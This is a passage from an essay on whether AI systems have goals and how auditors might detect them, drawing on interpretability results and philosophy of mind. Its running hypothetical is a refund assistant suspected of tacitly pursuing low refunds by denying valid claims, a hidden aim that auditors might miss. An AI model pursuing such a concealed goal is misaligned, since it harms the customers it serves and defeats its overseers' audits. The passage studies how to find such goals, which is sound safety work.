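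If its behaviour does point to the goal, the goal may be tacit. The Sokoban network's training took away 0.1 points for every step, and it learnt a tacit preference for short routes. Yet the values in its route channels don't fall as a route gets longer, so searching those values for a signal of route length would fail. The network favours short routes because routes grow only a few squares at a time, and a short one is usually the first to connect a box to a target. Taufeeque and colleagues found this by working out how the network builds its plans, and used it to make the network take the longer of two routes. Auditors may therefore be able to find and change a tacit preference, provided they study how the network chooses and don't just look for a signal that represents the preference.

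The auditors may also have searched in the wrong way. The GPT-OSS-20B researchers would have found little sign of a map if they had used only a linear probe. Someone who changed one layer at a time might have concluded that the model ignored the grid. Auditors can also look for the wrong thing. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that learns to find cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow, so a probe for cheese might miss what guides it.

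The auditors can check their method by using it to look for something the assistant certainly uses. If adding a receipt to a claim reliably changes the assistant's decision, they should be able to find activity that represents the receipt and reverse the decision by altering that activity. If the method fails this check, not finding a goal is very weak evidence that the assistant has none. Passing makes the evidence somewhat stronger, though a network may store a lasting aim quite differently from a fact about one customer.

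## Whether goals are discovered or projected

Suppose the auditors find nothing inside the refund assistant that represents low refunds, yet "it wants to keep refunds low" predicts its decisions very well. They could conclude that the assistant has this goal anyway, or that the goal is only their way of describing the assistant. Okasha sets out three options for similar claims about living things. Such a claim may state an objective fact. It may express an anthropomorphic bias, in which case scientists should drop it. Or it may be a heuristic that helps people think even if it isn't literally true. The last two options are *projectivist*, because on both, people project goals onto the world rather than discover them there.

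Portia spiders show how easy it is to project too much. A hunting spider seems to study the ground, then takes a detour around an obstacle, even though this means losing sight of its prey. Experiments have shown that the spider chooses its direction at each moment by a simple rule about the horizontal lines it can see, though the detour looks planned. Okasha concludes that explaining the detour by beliefs and desires would be anthropomorphic and get in the way of understanding it. But the experiments count against a plan more than against a goal, because someone who expected the spider to end up beside its prey would still usually be right.

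### One kind of thing or many

All samples of gold are made of the same kind of atom, so much of what we learn from one sample is true of the others. Philosophers call a category like this a *natural kind*. Okasha gives three reasons to doubt that goal-directedness is one.

1. Biologists use the word "function" constantly but seldom use "goal-directed".
2. The supposed examples have little in common. A tadpole becomes a frog, a salamander regrows a leg and a salmon finds its home stream, but knowing how one of these processes works tells us nothing about the others.
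3. Psychologists have found that people tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none. Perhaps the examples seem alike only because they all remind us of a person pursuing an aim.

The first reason is weak, because neuroscientists and psychologists do use the term. The third explains how we could all be mistaken but doesn't show that we are. People see faces in clouds, but real faces exist too. The second is the most serious, but a category can be useful and factual without being a natural kind. Sundials and quartz watches work in completely different ways, but it is still a fact that some keep better time than others.

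Even so, Okasha thinks that treating an organism as an agent with one overall purpose usually captures a "real pattern" in nature.

### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett looked for a position between treating beliefs and desires as objects in the head and treating them as fictions. He compared them to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is only a mathematical point, but engineers can use it to work out whether a crane will topple. Dennett also defined his "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere around every sock he had ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless.

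For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. He considered pictures made of 900 black or white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form black and white bars, except for nine dots that are the wrong colour, we can describe the bars in a few words and list the exceptions. Picking out one dot from 900 takes about 10 bits, so the exceptions need only about 90 bits. If a random quarter of the dots are wrong, even the most efficient description needs about 730 bits. If a random half are wrong, describing the bars saves nothing.

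Goals can shorten descriptions in the same way. In the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid, each cell switches on or off according to how many of its neighbours are on. A large enough arrangement of cells could work as a computer that plays chess. We could predict its next move by applying the rule to trillions of cells many thousands of times, or we could ask what a good chess player would do. The second method is far quicker, though it sometimes fails. Someone who could see every cell and knew the rule might still not notice that the cells were playing chess.

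Attributing a goal to a process can help us predict what it will do, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks that all goals are projections. Astrologers also see patterns, but as Dennett points out, people don't make money by betting on them.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define *interpretationism* as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. This standard may be too generous. Lederman and Mahowald accept that very simple creatures might meet it, and *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that some versions might even attribute beliefs and desires to thermometers. One response is *supplemented* interpretationism, which adds further conditions. For example, it could require that the system adapt when its actions have different effects.

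Two real patterns can also compete. Suppose one of the shop's two owners thinks the assistant wants low refunds, and the other thinks it wants short conversations. Each predicts whether it will pay each of 100 claims. They make the same prediction about 80 claims and are right about 75 of them. They disagree about the other 20, and each is right about 10, so both score 85. If nothing distinguishes the 10 disputed claims one owner got right from the 10 the other got right, neither can use the other's successes to improve.

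Dennett thinks such a tie could last indefinitely, and that no deeper fact would then make one interpretation correct. The owners could only choose whichever they found more convenient. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett objected that rival interpretations can differ much more than this, because they can lead to different forecasts, which a change of temperature scale never does. The owners, for example, would have bet against each other on 20 claims.

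Dennett's examples of lasting ties are imaginary, and he claims only that such ties are possible. The owners could try to break their tie by testing a case in which the two goals lead to different actions, such as a valid claim with a long story. Ties that survive every such test may be very rare, even though ties over last month's records are probably common.

### This cheese or any cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. Apart from cases like the grid with no cheese, they rely mainly on two difficulties.

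One is *granularity*, or how finely we describe a goal. A tennis player may want to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win before dark. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and whether it would settle for buffalo cheese or for legal ownership of the cheese. If each of ten details might or might not matter to the mouse, there are 1,024 possible versions of its goal.

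If the details matter independently, though, ten experiments may be enough to choose between them, rather than 1,024. For example, we can replace the cheese with another piece, or feed the mouse before the test. If the mouse runs just as eagerly to the new piece, its goal was not the original piece in particular.

Some questions about what a mouse wants may have no answer, since a mouse has no attitude to things like legal ownership. But a description can be imprecise and still be true. Nobody can say exactly where the Alps begin, yet Mont Blanc is certainly in them. Likewise, a mouse can clearly prefer cheese to an empty corner even if nothing settles whether it wants cheddar in particular.

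How finely to specify a goal is a more practical problem for trained networks. Once a network's weights are fixed, its response to an unfamiliar cheese may depend on accidents of its training, so two networks that both seem to want cheese could behave very differently. Anyone who says a network wants cheese should say which alternatives they have tried.

The other difficulty is that agents respond to each other, like the two mice near the same cheese. Researchers often simplify such problems by assuming that the agents are cooperating or that they are competing. But this assumes part of what we wanted to discover, such as whether the first mouse is being generous or bluffing when it steps away from the cheese.

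An experiment can sometimes help here too. If the second mouse follows the first, the first should double back for the cheese if it was bluffing, but has no reason to if it was being generous. More complicated groups may be impossible to analyse in practice, but this wouldn't show that their members have no goals, just as chess has a definite result under perfect play whether or not anyone can calculate it. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves suggest that a failure to measure something may only mean the model is inadequate.

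Rajcic and Søgaard propose observing AI systems in realistic simulations with other agents, without first deciding what the systems' goals are. This would avoid some disputes about words, but researchers would still have to choose which situations to simulate. They would also need some reason to expect the same behaviour elsewhere, and a well-tested claim about a system's goal is one such reason. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using goals as heuristics of this kind.

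### Relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues define an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that we have to make a choice before we can apply any of these four conditions, and conclude that agency is relative to a frame.

Niels Bohr's example of a person feeling their way with a stick illustrates the problem of boundaries, because we could count the stick as part of the person or part of the surroundings. We also have to choose which variables to include in a causal diagram and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Abel and colleagues joke that a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock, so we need some principle for excluding empty goals too.

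Agency can be relative to a reference frame and still be a matter of fact, as velocity is. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30, the passenger's velocity is 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the track. Neither velocity is more real than the other, but it would be wrong to say that the velocity relative to the track is 5. Similarly, it can be true that a mouse's frozen policy doesn't adapt to swapped controls, and also that the policy and its training process together do.

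The comparison has limits. We can convert one velocity into the other by adding or subtracting the train's speed, but Abel and colleagues have no general rule like this because they have not yet defined their frames mathematically. They also leave open how to choose a frame, though they mention that Dennett's approach could favour the one most useful for prediction.

More importantly, one of the four choices is what counts as pursuing a goal at all. This is more like choosing whether "speed" means average speed or top speed than like choosing between the train and the track. Both speeds are matters of fact about a car, but they answer different questions. Similarly, the predictive and causal-influence accounts can each give an objective result, but fixing the boundary and timescale doesn't settle which result should be called "having a goal".

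So a claim can depend on a choice and still be objective, but the choice can be abused. A shop owner who wanted to show that the assistant wasn't avoiding refunds could try several boundaries and report only the one that gave that result. Choosing the boundary before seeing the results would prevent this.

### The demand for an inner state

Jerry Fodor held a stronger form of realism, which Dennett calls "industrial-strength". He thought that patterns in people's behaviour reveal their beliefs and desires only if matching structures in the brain produce those patterns. Goldstein and Levinstein credit Fodor with the condition that a representation must help to cause behaviour. Applied to goals, this gives the *representationalist* view that a system has a goal only if some inner state represents the goal and directs the system towards it.

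The view that having a goal means representing it internally could settle which of the two owners is right, since only one of their proposed goals might be represented inside the assistant. It also explains why people who behave erratically can still have goals. As Okasha notes, people often change their minds or give up, so persistence can't be what makes their actions goal-directed. He considers inner representation the best hope for anyone who wants goal-directedness to be objective.

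Dennett replies that a clear pattern in behaviour need not come from a clear pattern inside. He made similar pictures of bars with two programs. One printed perfect bars and then added noise. The other started with blurred clusters of dots and repeatedly sharpened their edges, and it never contained any perfect bars. Selection can likewise produce behaviour that follows a sensible rule without representing the rule anywhere, just as birds' wings suit the laws of aerodynamics without representing them. The Sokoban network's tacit preference for short routes is an actual example.

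An inner state may not determine what the goal is either. In Rajcic and Søgaard's example, an astronaut travelling to the Evening Star is travelling to Venus, whether or not she knows they are the same. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* also argues against identifying a language model's beliefs, desires or intentions from its internal states alone.

On the representationalist view, natural selection has no goals because it has nowhere to store a representation of high fitness, and so cannot use one to determine which animals survive. A tadpole's genome might represent the adult frog, though Okasha regards this claim as more controversial than the claim that brain states represent things. Even if the genome does represent the frog, the goal would belong to the tadpole and not to selection. Ordinary markets also lack the goal of efficiency. A price can combine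 what many traders believe, but nothing in the market represents efficiency and steers trade towards it. A firm could have a goal if its board acts on a written profit target.

Many people would accept these results, since the other tests gave only limited support for goals in evolution and markets. It is harder to accept that our kidneys have no goal when they regulate the water in our blood, while a thermostat has one because it stores the number 20. Representationalists can exclude the thermostat by requiring a richer representation, but they then have to say how rich.

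Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, propose an objective standard that might help, based on how far a system's internal model extends into the past and future, and in particular whether the system can work out what would happen if it acted differently. People can do this, so they can have goals in the full sense. Evolution and the weather can't, although Beni and Friston allow that they may be directed towards outcomes in a more basic sense. This standard helps to identify which systems could have goals but not what the goals are, since a chess program that looks ten moves ahead might be trying to win or trying to lose.

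In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers suggests developing new categories that go beyond ordinary beliefs and desires to describe AI systems. Researchers could then report that a state represents a target and steers a network towards it, without first settling whether the network has a mind.

### When two tests disagree

These positions lead to different conclusions about the mouse with the swapped controls. Its history connects its behaviour to cheese, but it fails the causal-influence test.

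Someone who regards talk of goals as a bias can drop it and just say that the mouse issues the command for the side the smell comes from. This description loses little here, though a similar one would lose a great deal with a chess program. Someone who regards goals as heuristics can use different descriptions for different purposes. An engineer deciding how to retrain the mouse may find it helpful to treat it as seeking cheese, while someone predicting its next move should use the rule about smell. On this view the two tests don't contradict each other, because neither was meant to reveal what the mouse really wants.

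On Dennett's view, the mouse's cheese-seeking was a real pattern before the swap. After the swap, the rule about smell predicts the mouse's movements better than the simple claim that it is a rational agent that wants cheese. If both descriptions had kept predicting equally well, Dennett would let us choose either one.

We would follow Abel and colleagues in checking whether the tests were applied to the same system over the same period. If one person judged the policy alone and another included its training process, both could be right. If both judged the same frozen policy but defined a goal differently, they could agree on every fact about the policy and still disagree about whether to say it has a goal.

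A representationalist would expect at least one of the tests to be misleading. They would look inside the network for a state that sets cheese as the target, not one that only tracks where the cheese is. Until someone finds such a state, the representationalist should leave open whether the mouse wants cheese, however often the mouse reached the cheese before the swap.
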